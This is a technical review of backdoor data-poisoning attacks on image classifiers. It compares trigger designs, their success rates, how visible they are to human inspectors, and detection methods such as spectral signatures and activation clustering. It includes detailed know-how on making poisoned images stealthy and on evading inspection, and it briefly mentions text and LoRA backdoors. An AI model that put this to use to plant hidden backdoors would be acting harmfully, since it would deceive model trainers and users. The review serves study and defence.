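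The main tests used German traffic signs in 43 classes, with rotated, scaled and shifted copies that brought the training data to about 235,000 images. Each backdoor had to make the classifier label one class of sign as one other class, which is a narrower task than making it label every class as the target. These are the attack success rates in percent, averaged over five pairs of signs, with each range covering four amounts of poisoning.

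| Time of poisoning | The attacker knows | Adaptive mask | Static mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Neither data nor network | 88–92 | 22–54 |
| Before training | The data | 95–98 | 63–93 |
| During updates | Neither data nor network | 85–93 | 51–81 |
| During updates | The network | 85–95 | – |
| During updates | The data | 86–93 | 51–88 |
| During updates | Both | 94–96 | – |

The adaptive mask was more reliable, especially with few poisoned images or little knowledge. Access to the training data helped the static mask most, raising its success rate from 51 to 88 percent when 10,000 images were poisoned before training. Liao and colleagues suggest that the static mask must appear on many different pictures, or the network will memorise those pictures instead of the mask. The data split supports this. Without access, the attacker drew from a set with only about 550 images per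 class on average, so 10,000 poisoned images of one sign must have included many copies.

In their abstract, Liao and colleagues report a success rate above 90 percent at an injection rate of around 1 percent, even for an attacker who knows neither the data nor the network. That injection rate is lower than their results support. In the tests with poisoning before training, it ranged from 1.7 to 4.7 percent, and the least informed attacker passed 90 percent only at 2.8 and 4.7 percent. The result closest to the abstract came from poisoning during updates, where six poisoned images in each batch of 128 gave 90.03 percent success and lowered accuracy by 0.67 points. Liao and colleagues call this an injection rate of 1.4 percent, which matches 1,500 poisoned images divided by all of the roughly 106,000 images set aside for updating. But they measured success after 250 batches, when the network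 had processed only about 32,000 images, nearly 5 percent of them poisoned.

They also tried two other datasets, using one pair of classes from each. On handwritten digits, the static mask needed a change of one brightness level and 10 poisoned images in a training set of 55,000 to make the classifier label almost every 0 carrying the mask as a 2. The background of a digit is pure black, so a grid of pixels with the value 1 never occurs in a clean image. This is close to the zero-variation case that Wang and colleagues analysed.

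On CIFAR-10, both masks made the network classify more than 98 percent of airplanes as birds at a limit of 10 levels, with an accuracy loss of 0.5 percent. This took about 500 batches, each with 10 poisoned images out of 128, or around 8 percent. The network learned the backdoor early but lost about 8 percent of its accuracy. It then recovered the accuracy while attack success fell to 10 percent, and only later did well on both. Attack success exceeded 90 percent on all three datasets, but only the digits reached that level with 1 percent poisoning or less.

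Raising the limit from 4 to 10 levels steadily improved the adaptive mask's results, while the static mask's results went up and down. With ten poisoned images per batch, an adaptive mask of 6 levels did about as well as a static mask of 10 levels.

### Why optimised noise suits correct labels

A network has little reason to learn an arbitrary trigger when the poisoned images are correctly labelled. In *Narcissus*, Zeng and colleagues measured how much poisoning it takes to make the network learn one anyway. On CIFAR-10, a patch and a blended picture succeeded more than 90 percent of the time only when 70 percent of the target class's training images carried them. At that level, accuracy on clean images of the target class fell from 94 to about 85 percent, while no other class was below 89 percent.

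An optimised pattern gives the attacker a head start. Lin and colleagues describe this with the last layer of the network, which computes a score for each class k as a weighted sum, w_k · φ(x), of the image's feature values φ(x). If the pattern changes those feature values by v on average, it raises the score of the target class t relative to class k by

(w_t − w_k) · v

If this value is positive, the image moves in the right direction, but it changes class only if the rise is larger than the lead its true class had. The condition Lin and colleagues give for images to cross the boundary, that the value is positive for most classes, is therefore not quite enough. Suppose "truck" leads "bird" by 10 points on a photograph of a truck, and the optimised pattern raises "bird" by 6 points on a clean network. Poisoning then has to add a little over 4 points, compared with more than 10 for an arbitrary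 pattern.

A side experiment in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that optimised noise gets its head start from how strongly networks initially respond to it, not from what it depicts. A common explanation, which the paper gives a version of, is that the noise contains features of the target class. But in the experiment, resemblance to the target class was no advantage in itself. Xu, Liu and colleagues shrank a photograph of a car to eight by eight pixels and pasted it onto correctly labelled training images. It worked on 94.42 percent of test images as a trigger for "airplane", but on only 74.64 percent as a trigger for "automobile". A likely reason is that an image labelled "automobile" already contains a car, so the network gains little from learning the extra one. The test used a patch and a single photograph, so it is only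 indirect evidence about noise.

### Narcissus: a few dozen correctly labelled images

The attacker in *Narcissus* knows only images of the target class and the general nature of the task. To train the substitute network, the attacker combines these images with related pictures from elsewhere that share no classes with the victim's data. The objective is the one above, averaged over target-class images alone. Since these images already show birds, the optimisation looks for noise that further raises the network's confidence in the label "bird". Zeng and colleagues describe such noise as pointing towards the inside of the class. They argue that its direction depends little on which other classes the victim's network distinguishes, which would explain why the attacker doesn't need images of them.

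The table gives their success rates in percent, averaged over three repetitions. The blended picture and the patch are arbitrary triggers that use the same number of poisoned images.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Narcissus, correct labels | Blend, correct labels | Blend, changed labels | Patch, changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 50,000 | 97.36 | 1.40 | 77.99 | 88.12 |
| PubFig (faces) | 3 of 12,454 | 99.89 | 1.55 | 30.17 | 0.00 |
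| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 of 100,000 | 85.81 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

In 2022 this was a large improvement over other clean-label attacks. On CIFAR-10, Turner and colleagues' method for making correctly labelled poison easier to learn reached 3.21 percent with 25 images. The noise also beat triggers with changed labels, even though changing the labels makes an attack easier. All these Narcissus results come from noise at three times its training strength, up to 48 levels.

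The attacker did not need to know the design of the victim's network. Zeng and colleagues tested nine pairings of substitute and victim on CIFAR-10, using three network designs, and success ranged from 82 to 100 percent. The substitute that classified clean images most accurately worked best against every victim design. Cutting the training limit from 16 levels to 2 reduced success to about 31 percent, still far above the other clean-label attacks.

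### Grond: the same strength in training and at test

Xu and colleagues' attack, Grond, also uses correct labels, but its optimisation averages over images of all classes to find noise that makes the classifier mistake trucks and cats for birds. Xu and colleagues limit the noise to 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and do not magnify it at test time, so it distorts the images much less than the magnified noise of Narcissus. Tajalli and colleagues measured a PSNR of 30.7 dB for Grond on CIFAR-10 and 14.9 dB for Narcissus.

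The attacker in Grond also controls training, and adjusts the network after each pass through the data so that the backdoor leaves a smaller trace in its weights. The adjustment has little effect on the success rate when nobody applies a defence. On the InceptionNeXt network, the attack worked on 96.81 percent of images without the adjustment and 96.86 percent with it.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Xu and colleagues report 98.04 percent success at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, 93.51 percent at 1 percent, 92.91 percent at 0.5 percent and 90.10 percent at 0.3 percent. Success was 94.11 percent on a 200-class selection from ImageNet, again at 8 levels, and 95.36 percent on traffic signs at 16 levels.

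They also changed the pattern while keeping the limit of 8 levels, the correct labels and the rest of the training the same. Random noise succeeded on 1.28 percent of images, noise optimised separately for each image on 69.33 percent, and a single pattern optimised for all images on 98.04 percent. If the random noise's values were spread evenly between −8 and 8, its mean squared error was about 21, compared with about 56 for the Grond pattern that Tajalli and colleagues measured. That difference in strength seems far too small to explain a gap of 97 points. Classifiers can also learn random noise, since Wu and Wang's blended noise succeeded every time with changed labels. An arbitrary pattern fails because of the combination of correct labels and a tight limit.

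### IU: a pattern for every class

In the attack that Lin and colleagues call IU, "universal" refers to the target classes. The attacker prepares 1,000 noise patterns, one for each ImageNet class, and can target any class at test time by adding its pattern to an image. Each pattern is also universal in the older sense that it works on many images. The number of poisoned images is a difficulty, because if each backdoor took 120, all 1,000 backdoors would take up around a tenth of the training set.

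Lin and colleagues therefore make the patterns depend on one another. They use a pretrained network to describe each class by a code of 50 zeros and ones, and link classes whose codes are similar. A second network then generates all 1,000 patterns together, so that linked classes receive related patterns. Learning the trigger for one kind of dog should then help the victim's network learn the trigger for another. The objective includes the PSNR penalty described earlier and an attack loss, which is small when a pretrained network assigns the triggered image to the intended class. The attacker then adds the patterns to some training images and changes their labels.

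Their abstract reports success rates of up to 91.3 percent and poisoning rates as low as 0.16 percent, but it doesn't make clear whether the highest success rate came with the lowest poisoning rate. With about 1,300 images in each of 1,000 classes, 0.16 percent is around 2,000 images, or two for each target class.

### The same noise on four datasets

Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks, including Narcissus and Grond, under one protocol. With correct labels, the poisoning rate can't exceed the target class's share of the training set, so they used lower maximum rates on datasets with many classes. The table adds the approximate class poisoning rate, calculated from the usual dataset sizes. Success rates are in percent, for a ResNet-18.

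| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Class poisoning rate | Narcissus | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 3% | 98.9 | 76.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 50% | 100 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3% | 30% | 33.1 | 43.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.7% | 70% | 70.9 | 58.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.3% | 60% | 98.97 | 74.29 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.4% | 80% | 98.82 | 76.32 |
| Imagenette | 0.3% | 3% | 13.6 | 1.81 |
| Imagenette | 5% | 50% | 86.1 | 60.2 |

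At a poisoning rate of 0.3 percent, Narcissus worked on almost every CIFAR-10 image but only about one in seven Imagenette images, and Grond hardly worked on Imagenette. The ordinary patch with changed labels reached 86.7 percent on Imagenette at the same rate. Only about 28 Imagenette images were poisoned, but that cannot fully explain the weak results, because 25 were enough for Narcissus on CIFAR-10 in the original paper. Perhaps the substitute network produced a less effective pattern for Imagenette, which has larger pictures and far fewer of them. The near-perfect result on Tiny-ImageNet needs qualification because the noise changed pixels by up to 150 levels at test time.

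Grond's 76.6 percent on CIFAR-10 is well below the 90.10 percent that Xu and colleagues published for the same network design and poisoning rate. Xu co-wrote both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the gap. Because two runs of one attack differed by 13 points, a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one attack is stronger than another.

### How much of the success comes from poisoning

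If an optimised pattern already fools clean networks, its success rate overstates what the poisoned images contributed. The attacker could have achieved some of that success without poisoning the training set, by adding the pattern to test images as an ordinary adversarial example. This objection is strongest for IU, because its attack loss directly rewards patterns that fool a clean ResNet-18, and poisoning may amount to two images per class. Lin and colleagues also use a ResNet-18 as their main victim. The objection also applies to the result in *Narcissus* with three poisoned faces, since three images give a network very little to learn from and the noise was three times as strong at test time as in training.

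The clean-model test answers the objection, and Liao and colleagues ran it for their adaptive mask. They added masks of increasing strength to the same five kinds of traffic sign, without poisoning any training data, and counted how often the target class came out:

| Limit on the mask (levels) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without poisoning (%) | 1.6 | 28.38 | 74.68 | 90.76 |

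At 10 levels, the strength used in the backdoor experiments, the mask alone almost never worked, but the backdoored networks responded to it 85 to 98 percent of the time. Nearly all of that success depended on poisoning. At 40 levels, the mask worked so often without poisoning that a backdoor could have added at most nine percentage points. Poisoning let the attacker reach about 90 percent success with a mask a quarter as strong, or 12 dB fainter.

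*Narcissus* tests its noise at 48 levels, which is above the strength at which Liao's mask worked without a backdoor. The noise in *Narcissus* may not fool a clean network as often as that mask did. Liao and colleagues fitted each mask to a single kind of sign, and they do not say whether they tested it on the same network they had used to compute it. Both would make their mask more effective than a pattern that has to work on every class and on an unfamiliar network. Still, without the clean-model result for comparison, a success rate at 48 levels is weak evidence about the effect of 25 poisoned images.

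The results of Tajalli and colleagues offer some indirect evidence of how well the noise would work on a clean network. If they used the same noise at both poisoning rates, and if more poisoning does not weaken the attack, then the success rate at the lower poisoning rate is an upper limit on the success rate against a clean network. For Narcissus, that limit is 13.6 percent on Imagenette and 33.1 percent on CIFAR-100. With more poisoning, success rose to 86.1 and 70.9 percent, so much of the attack's success on those datasets came from the poisoned images. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, success was about 99 percent even at the lower rate, so the limit is too high to be useful.

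A clean-model test is a fair control only if the clean network matches the victim's in everything except the poison, with the same design, training procedure and original images, correctly labelled. The clean network should not be the substitute network, because the attacker fitted the noise to it. The control also has to use the pattern at test strength, which for Narcissus means the magnified noise. Tajalli and colleagues make a similar comparison inside the network. For each channel of a late layer, they divide the trigger's effect in the backdoored network by its effect in a clean network trained on the same data. This avoids mistaking a strong trigger for a strong backdoor merely because it changes the image a lot.

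Optimising the pattern can matter even when the optimised pattern has a low success rate on a clean network. In the example of the truck that leads "bird" by 10 points, suppose the pattern contributes 6 points and poisoning contributes 5. The pattern alone fails, and so does poisoning with an arbitrary pattern, but the optimised pattern and poisoning succeed together. Subtracting the clean-model result would attribute the whole effect to poisoning, while subtracting the arbitrary-pattern result would attribute it all to optimisation. To separate the two contributions, an experimenter should run both controls with patterns of equal length and report how far the class scores moved as well as how many images changed class.

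## Whether people can spot the altered images

Researchers who call a trigger invisible may mean that a viewer couldn't tell an altered image from its original when shown both together, that a viewer shown only the altered image couldn't recognise it as altered, or that someone browsing a dataset would scroll past it without noticing anything unusual. Evidence for one of these claims may provide little support for the others.

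A side-by-side test is the hardest one for a trigger to pass, because viewers who can't spot the change with both images in front of them won't spot it with less information. But a trainer rarely has to rely on this test, since anyone with the original file can have a computer subtract one image from the other and find changes too small for a person to see, even a single brightness level. The other two claims matter more for a trainer who doesn't have the originals.

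### Forty people and fifty traffic signs

The best evidence on blended pictures and sinusoids comes from a test of a different trigger, which warps the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, picked 25 images at random from the German traffic-sign dataset. For each of five triggers, they altered copies of all 25 and mixed them with the originals to make a set of 50. They taught 40 people how each attack worked and what its traces looked like, then asked them to judge whether each image was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers per trigger.

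*BppAttack* (2022) reports a repeat of this test with the same settings, and adds a trigger that reduces the number of colour levels in the image. The results of both studies, in percent, were:

| Trigger | Altered images missed, 2021 | 2022 | Clean images called altered, 2021 | 2022 | All errors, 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Blended picture | 1.4 | 2.3 | 10.1 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
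| Sinusoid (SIG) | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Imitation reflection (ReFool) | 2.3 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 14.5 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 38.6 | 42.0 | 17.4 | 21.8 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | – | 50.7 | – | 48.1 | – | 49.4 |

(With equal numbers of clean and altered images, the 2022 total for warping should be 31.9, so one of the three published figures is probably a slip.)

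In 2021, viewers almost always spotted the blended picture and the sinusoid, missing them in about 1.4 and 2.7 percent of answers respectively. The warp fooled them on 28 percent of all images. Nguyen and Tran describe this as four times the best earlier result, the 7.7 percent for reflections, but the ratio is about 3.6.

The conditions favoured the viewers, who knew what to look for and were shown a set in which half of the images were altered. The set also included the original of every altered sign, so a viewer with a good memory could compare the two. The test therefore falls between a side-by-side comparison and judging an image without its original.

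It also applies better to images in use than to training images. Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker who trains the network and delivers the finished model, so the customer never handles the poisoned training set and can only come across the trigger in a picture submitted to the classifier.

### The missing strengths

How often people notice a blend or a sinusoid must depend on its strength, but Nguyen and Tran show the older triggers only as pictures and give neither the blend ratio nor the amplitude. Natural guesses would be a blend ratio of 0.2 and, for the sinusoid, the original amplitude of 20 levels. A ratio of 0.2 is common, and *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned images, still uses it with a Hello Kitty picture.

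If the ratio was 0.2, the viewers saw the cartoon at a strength that Chen and colleagues, who introduced it as a trigger, considered clearly visible. Chen and colleagues had also planted working backdoors with the cartoon at a tenth of that strength in the training images. Neither viewer study reports results for more than one strength of the blend or the sinusoid, so we can't tell from the low error rates how faint either trigger would have to be before people began to miss it.

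The comparison between triggers was also uneven. Nguyen and Tran tried several settings for their warp and used one that they judged by eye to be almost invisible. They do not report adjusting the older triggers in the same way. The results are good evidence that people easily notice the older triggers as Nguyen and Tran rendered them, but weak evidence that blending or adding stripes is always easier to notice than warping.

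How visible a trigger is also depends on the image it is added to. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) shows blended images in which Hello Kitty is easy to see on an all-white area and much harder to see against a busy background. This is the attackers' own judgement and not a viewer test, but it suggests that blends are hard to hide in traffic signs, because much of a sign is flat colour. Warping is also hard to hide in signs. The two warped images that viewers detected most often had a round sign that was not quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge.

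### Misses and false alarms

The total error rate combines misses, which let poisoned images through, and false alarms, which waste an inspector's time on clean ones. In 2021 the total for blended pictures was 5.7 percent, almost all of it from false alarms. Viewers missed very few blends but labeled one in ten clean signs as altered.

Nguyen and Tran explain that a better-hidden trigger also leads to more errors on clean images, because viewers become unsure about everything. This fits the warp but not the blend, which viewers rarely missed. Another explanation is that ordinary photographs of signs contain glare, dirt and blur that resemble a faint second picture. Imitation reflections caused even more false alarms, 13.1 percent. The sinusoid caused only 2.6 percent, and few real signs have regular stripes across the whole frame. The 2022 study found the same order.

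Counting misses and false alarms separately makes it possible to distinguish good eyesight from a suspicious temperament. A viewer who calls every image altered never misses a trigger, but cannot see anything either. The usual measure of how well a viewer tells the two kinds apart is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of altered images the viewer calls altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images the viewer calls altered. z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If the two rates are equal, d′ is zero, however often the viewer calls images altered.

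The pooled answers from 2021 give a d′ of about 3.5 for the blended picture, 3.9 for the sinusoid and 1.2 for the warp. Viewers missed the sinusoid slightly more often than the blend, but they told it from clean images better because they raised far fewer false alarms. Even for the warp, d′ is well above the zero expected from random guessing. Nguyen and Tran note that viewers missed 38.6 percent of the warped images, not far from the 50 percent that guessers would miss, but the viewers called only 17.4 percent of the clean images altered, while guessers would have called half of them altered.

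In the 2022 study, d′ for the trigger that reduces colour levels was 0.03, so viewers were in effect guessing, though people in the same study almost always caught the blend and the sinusoid. The order of the results also matches PSNR, one of the distortion measures. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues found that the blend was the most distorted of these four triggers by PSNR, followed by the patch, the warp and the reduced colours (40.5 dB). Viewers' total errors rise in the same order in both studies, though the images were different and the settings may have been too.

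### One altered picture among five

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used another kind of test in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*. Their attack targets people who enlarge a small training dataset with computer-generated pictures. The attacker makes a fixed change to the generator's internal description of a picture, and the generator turns the changed description into an altered image with a correct label.

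Twenty people, briefed on what triggers typically look like, tried to pick the one poisoned image from groups of five. There were 200 groups for each of three datasets. The participants chose wrongly 80.78 percent of the time on small CIFAR-10 pictures, 80.43 percent on larger photographs from ImageNet and 79.45 percent on photographs of cars. The average was 80.22 percent, about the same as the 80 percent expected from random guessing.

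The "success fooling rates" in the WaNet paper and in Xiang and colleagues' paper are not comparable, even though Xiang and colleagues say that they follow the WaNet protocol. In the traffic-sign test, viewers judged each image separately, so guessing would give an error rate of 50 percent. In the one-in-five test, guessing would give 80 percent. So rates of 28 percent in the first test and 80 percent in the second do not mean that the second trigger is about three times as hard to see.

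Suppose that a viewer looking for the warp picks the most suspicious-looking image in each group of five, and that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for clean and altered images. A d′ of 1.2 would then give an error rate of about 43 percent, compared with 28 percent for the same people and the same trigger in the other test.

Some researchers report the share of correct answers instead, so a higher figure means the trigger is easier to spot. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) reports a test that used text instead of images, in which 34 people tried to pick the altered sample out of five. Guessing would give 20 percent. For one trigger, 97.1 percent of people found the altered sample, but only 44.1 percent did after the attackers reworded the trigger to sound more natural. Xiang and colleagues would report these results as error rates of 2.9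 and 55.9 percent.

In a one-in-five test, a viewer's general suspicion does not affect the result, because everyone has to choose exactly one image per group. But viewers know that each group contains an altered image, so the test does not measure false alarms in a set that may contain none.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that their trigger is effectively imperceptible. If all 20 people judged all 600 groups, the average comes from 12,000 choices, and chance alone would rarely move it by more than 0.7 percentage points. The larger weakness is that they never showed viewers a trigger known to be visible. People who had stopped paying attention, perhaps after the first thousand images, would also have been wrong 80 percent of the time. Including some groups with an obvious blend would have ruled out inattention. The 2022 traffic-sign study had such a check, since its viewers caught the older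 triggers.

The result also does not apply to blended or added triggers. Xiang and colleagues tested only their own attack, in which the generator redraws the picture after the change and can make the trace less visible. A cartoon or a sinusoid laid over the finished pixels is not redrawn afterwards.

### Browsing without a warning

In both kinds of test, viewers knew they were looking for altered images and knew roughly what the alterations looked like. Someone checking the quality of training images knows neither. A small trial in *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) comes closer to this situation, though again with text. It mixed one poisoned sentence with 99 clean film-review sentences and asked six doctoral students to point out anything they believed to be poisoned. The students had unlimited time, but they could not see the labels and did not know how many sentences were poisoned, or whether any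 were. Two of the six found the poisoned sentence.

The paper draws no conclusions from such a small trial and notes that one poisoned item in 100 is unrealistically high. The students had also all read the paper on the attack, so they were far better prepared than someone casually browsing the data. A comparable test for images would hide triggers in a dataset at realistic rates, give people an unrelated task such as sorting or cropping, and record whether anyone mentioned the pattern. Without such a test, the figures from warned viewers are best treated as an upper limit on what a casual viewer would notice.

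### The odds of meeting a poisoned image

An inspector can only notice a trigger in an image that she opens. If a share p of the images is poisoned and she looks at n of them at random, the chance that she meets at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Chen and colleagues found that 115 poisoned faces in a dataset of about 600,000 could be enough for an attack success rate above 80 percent. A random sample of 1,000 faces from that dataset would contain at least one poisoned face about 17 percent of the time, and an inspector would need to look at roughly 15,600 faces to raise that chance to 95 percent. At a poisoning rate of 0.3 percent, which was enough for a blended picture to work on most CIFAR-10 images, a sample of 1,000 would contain at least one poisoned image about 95 percent of the time.

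Clean-label attacks with stripes or ramps usually need to alter a much larger share of one class. If 30 percent of the target class carries the trigger, a random sample of ten images from that class will include at least one altered image about 97 percent of the time. The inspector does not know which class is the target, but checking ten images from every class in a ten-class dataset takes only 100 images. There is an 85 percent chance that at least two of the ten images from the target class carry the trigger, which makes it easier to notice because the same faint stripes on two unrelated images of planes are much more suspicious than stripes on one.

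The sampling odds for several attacks are:

| Attack | Images inspected | Chance of meeting at least one poisoned image |
|---|---|---|
| 115 relabelled faces in 600,000 | 1,000 at random | 17% |
| The same | 10 under the target person's name | about 89% |
| 150 relabelled images in CIFAR-10 | 1,000 at random | 95% |
| The same | 10 from the target class | 26% |
| Sinusoid or ramp on 30% of one class | 10 from the target class | 97% |
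| 25 correctly labelled images in CIFAR-10 | 1,000 at random | 39% |
| The same | 10 from the target class | 5% |

The 89 percent for faces is high because relabelling puts all the poisoned images under one name. The average person in that dataset has fewer than 470 pictures, so 115 added poisoned images make up about a fifth of the total under that name. But there are 1,283 names, and checking ten pictures under each means opening almost 13,000, which is hardly less work than a random search. Checking by name does let the inspector see the poisoned faces next to pictures of the person they supposedly show.

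Meeting a poisoned image is not the same as recognising it, and when poisoned images are rare, false alarms can bury the real finds. Suppose an inspector has the same hit and false-alarm rates as the 2021 viewers had for blended pictures, and looks at 1,000 images of which three are poisoned. She will probably catch all three, but she will also flag about 100 clean images. With the sinusoid on 30 of 100 images in a class, viewers with the 2021 rates would flag about 29 poisoned images and only two clean ones. (A real inspector would probably become less ready to call an image altered after hundreds of ordinary ones, which would mean fewer false alarms but also more misses.)

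Because a clean-label attack poisons so many images, it can also be detected by an inspector who usually misses the trigger. Say the trigger is much fainter, and she recognises it in only one altered image out of ten. If 30 percent of a class carries it and she looks at 100 images from that class, she has a 95 percent chance of recognising it at least once. At a poisoning rate of 0.3 percent, her chance is only 26 percent, even if she looks at 1,000 images from the whole dataset.

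### Wrong labels as a clue

An attacker who changes labels can succeed with fewer poisoned images, but the wrong label on each one gives people a second clue besides the trigger. Xiang and colleagues note that this weakness remains even when the trigger is very faint.

A wrong label can be a far stronger clue than the trigger itself. Suppose an inspector recognises nine wrong labels out of ten. At a poisoning rate of 0.3 percent, she has a 93 percent chance of finding at least one poisoned image among 1,000, compared with 26 percent if she relies on the faint trigger. She does not need to know anything about backdoors. If she corrects the labels throughout the dataset, she also removes most of the link between the trigger and the target class, even if she never notices the trigger.

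How obvious a wrong label is depends on the task. Anyone can tell a truck from a bird, but an inspector who doesn't know the 1,283 people in a face dataset can spot a wrong name only by comparing the picture with others under that name. Datasets also contain accidental errors. If these affected 1 percent of labels, a sample of 1,000 images would include about ten of them along with three poisoned images, and the inspector might attribute all 13 to carelessness. The poisoned images would all have the same wrong label, but three images are weak evidence of a pattern.

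Clean-label triggers therefore depend more on being invisible. An attacker who changes labels relies mainly on poisoning few images and on inspectors not reading labels closely, and a fainter trigger does not help against an inspector who does. When the labels are correct, only the trigger can reveal the attack, and a sinusoid or ramp has to go unnoticed in hundreds or thousands of images. On the traffic signs, trained viewers missed the sinusoid less than 3 percent of the time. If the sinusoid they saw was about as strong as those usually used in training, correct labels would not have hidden the attack from an inspector who knew about such stripes.

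Optimised noise weakens this rule because it can work with correct labels and very few images. *Narcissus* poisons 25 images in CIFAR-10, so a random sample of ten images from the target class includes a poisoned one only about 5 percent of the time, and that one is correctly labelled. Such an attack is hard to find by browsing, even if the noise is not completely invisible.

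## Detecting altered images in the training set and at the input

A program can examine every image in a training set, but it needs a measurable property that separates poisoned images from clean ones. Pixel values rarely have such a property when the trigger is faint, so most detectors run the images through a network trained on the suspect data and look for anomalies in the network's computations. Detectors, like human viewers, are evaluated by their detection rate, which is the share of poisoned images they flag, and their false-alarm rate.

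### Distance from the average image

The simplest test averages all the training images and discards those farthest from the average in Euclidean distance. When Chen and colleagues discarded the farthest 5 percent, they removed none of their poisoned images. They tried the test on near-copies of a single face photograph and on faces with blended glasses, but not on whole-image blends.

Arithmetic suggests that the test would do no better on those. If m is the average image, blending a key k into an image x changes its difference from the average to

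(1 − α)(x − m) + α(k − m)

Suppose the photograph x and the key k are equally far from the average image m, in perpendicular directions. At α = 0.2, the blended image's squared distance from m is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 times the original, so the image is about 18 percent closer to the average. Fading the photograph reduces the squared distance by more than the key adds, so a test that discards the images farthest from the average would tend to discard clean images first.

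An added signal moves images only slightly farther from the average image. If pixel values vary with a standard deviation of 64 levels, a typical 32-by-32 colour image is about 3,550 levels from the average. A sinusoid with Δ = 20 has a length of about 780, which increases that distance by 2 percent, to about 3,630.

Chen and colleagues also considered counting the images under each label, since relabelled images enlarge the target class. They rejected the idea because the number of pictures per person in their dataset already varied widely. On a dataset with exactly 5,000 images in every class, the count would be a much better clue.

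### Why a faint trigger is easier to find inside the network

Even a trigger that is faint in the pixels must have a large effect on the network's output. If "truck" leads "bird" by 10 points, as in the earlier example, the network can fit the label "bird" only by turning the trigger into a change in the image's features large enough to close the gap. The gap is the same whether the trigger changes the pixels by 200 levels or by four, so training has to amplify a faint trigger more than a strong one. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give the same reason for searching the features: the trigger alone strongly indicates the class, so training leads the network to amplify it.

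The argument is weaker for correctly labelled training images, because their content already matches the label and the trigger doesn't have to override it. The trigger has to override the content only at test time, when the attacker adds it to an image from another class. A clean-label trigger may therefore be hard to find in the training set and still cause a large change in the features of test images.

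### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry's method looks for a small group of images that stretches the features of a class in one direction. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and then, for each class:

1. computes the features of every image with that label, from a late layer of the network;
2. subtracts the average, so that the features are centred on zero;
3. finds the direction along which the centred features vary most (the top singular vector);
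4. scores each image by its squared distance from the centre along that direction;
5. removes the images with the highest scores.

The defender then trains a new network on what is left.

In one test, Tran and colleagues put a single grey pixel on photographs of planes and labelled them "bird". This moved the average feature vector of the "bird" class by only about 8 percent of its length. But the top singular value, which measures the spread along the strongest direction, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. When they put a brown pixel on photographs of cars and labelled them "cat", it rose from 1,017 to 1,884.

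The same procedure failed on raw pixels, and it should fail on them for whole-image triggers too. In the linear model described earlier, differences in overall brightness give natural photographs a standard deviation of about 1,660 levels along one direction. A blended picture with a length of 1,250 levels, added to a tenth of the images in a class, contributes a standard deviation of only 375 levels. Brightness would therefore still be the direction of greatest variation, and the highest-scoring images would be unusually light or dark photographs.

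Tran and colleagues prove when the method is sure to work. Let p be the poisoned share of a class, and σ the largest standard deviation of the clean or the poisoned images in any direction. If the averages of the two groups are at least

σ√(6/p)

apart, a threshold on the distance along the strongest direction misplaces less than a share p of each group. With 150 relabelled images added to 5,000 real birds, p is about 2.9 percent and the gap has to be 14σ. With 2,500 relabelled images, p is a third and 4.2σ is enough. (In pixels, 4.2 times 1,660 is about 7,000 levels, more than five times the length of the blend.) The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues say that they made no effort to find the best constants.

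The method produces false alarms by design. From every class, it removes 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender thinks possible. If that number is 250 on CIFAR-10, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of these are clean, so the false-alarm rate is 7 percent even if the method catches every poisoned image.

Tran and colleagues report that it often caught all of them. After removal and retraining, triggered images fooled the new network at a rate within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. But their triggers were single pixels and small X and L shapes, and all the poisoned images in a test came from one class and were labeled as another. If all the poisoned images labeled "bird" show planes, they differ from real birds in the same way, which makes them easier to find than a mixture of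 planes, trucks and frogs.

The squared distance also fails to separate poisoned images from clean ones when half of a class carries the trigger, because the average then lies midway between the two groups, however far apart they are. Adding a sinusoid to 5 percent of CIFAR-10 while keeping the labels correct, for example, poisons exactly half of the target class.

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, a method from 2018, also takes the features of one class at a time. It reduces them to a few dimensions, then splits them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. If the class contains poisoned images, they should form one of the groups. K-means returns two groups even for a clean class, where the split should be arbitrary, so the defender has to decide whether the split separates poisoned images from clean ones.

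The silhouette score is one way to judge this. For each image, let a be the average distance to the other images in its own group, and b the average distance to the images in the other group. The image's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the overall score is the average over all images. A score near 1 means two tight, distant groups, and a score near zero means that they overlap. Tajalli and colleagues computed it for the true division into clean and poisoned training images, so their scores show how well separated the groups are and not whether a clustering algorithm would find them. These are their results for a ResNet-18:

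| Dataset | Blend, 0.3% poisoned | Blend, 5% poisoned | Patch, 0.3% poisoned | Patch, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.276 | 0.473 | 0.355 | 0.507 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.379 | 0.435 | 0.462 | 0.511 |
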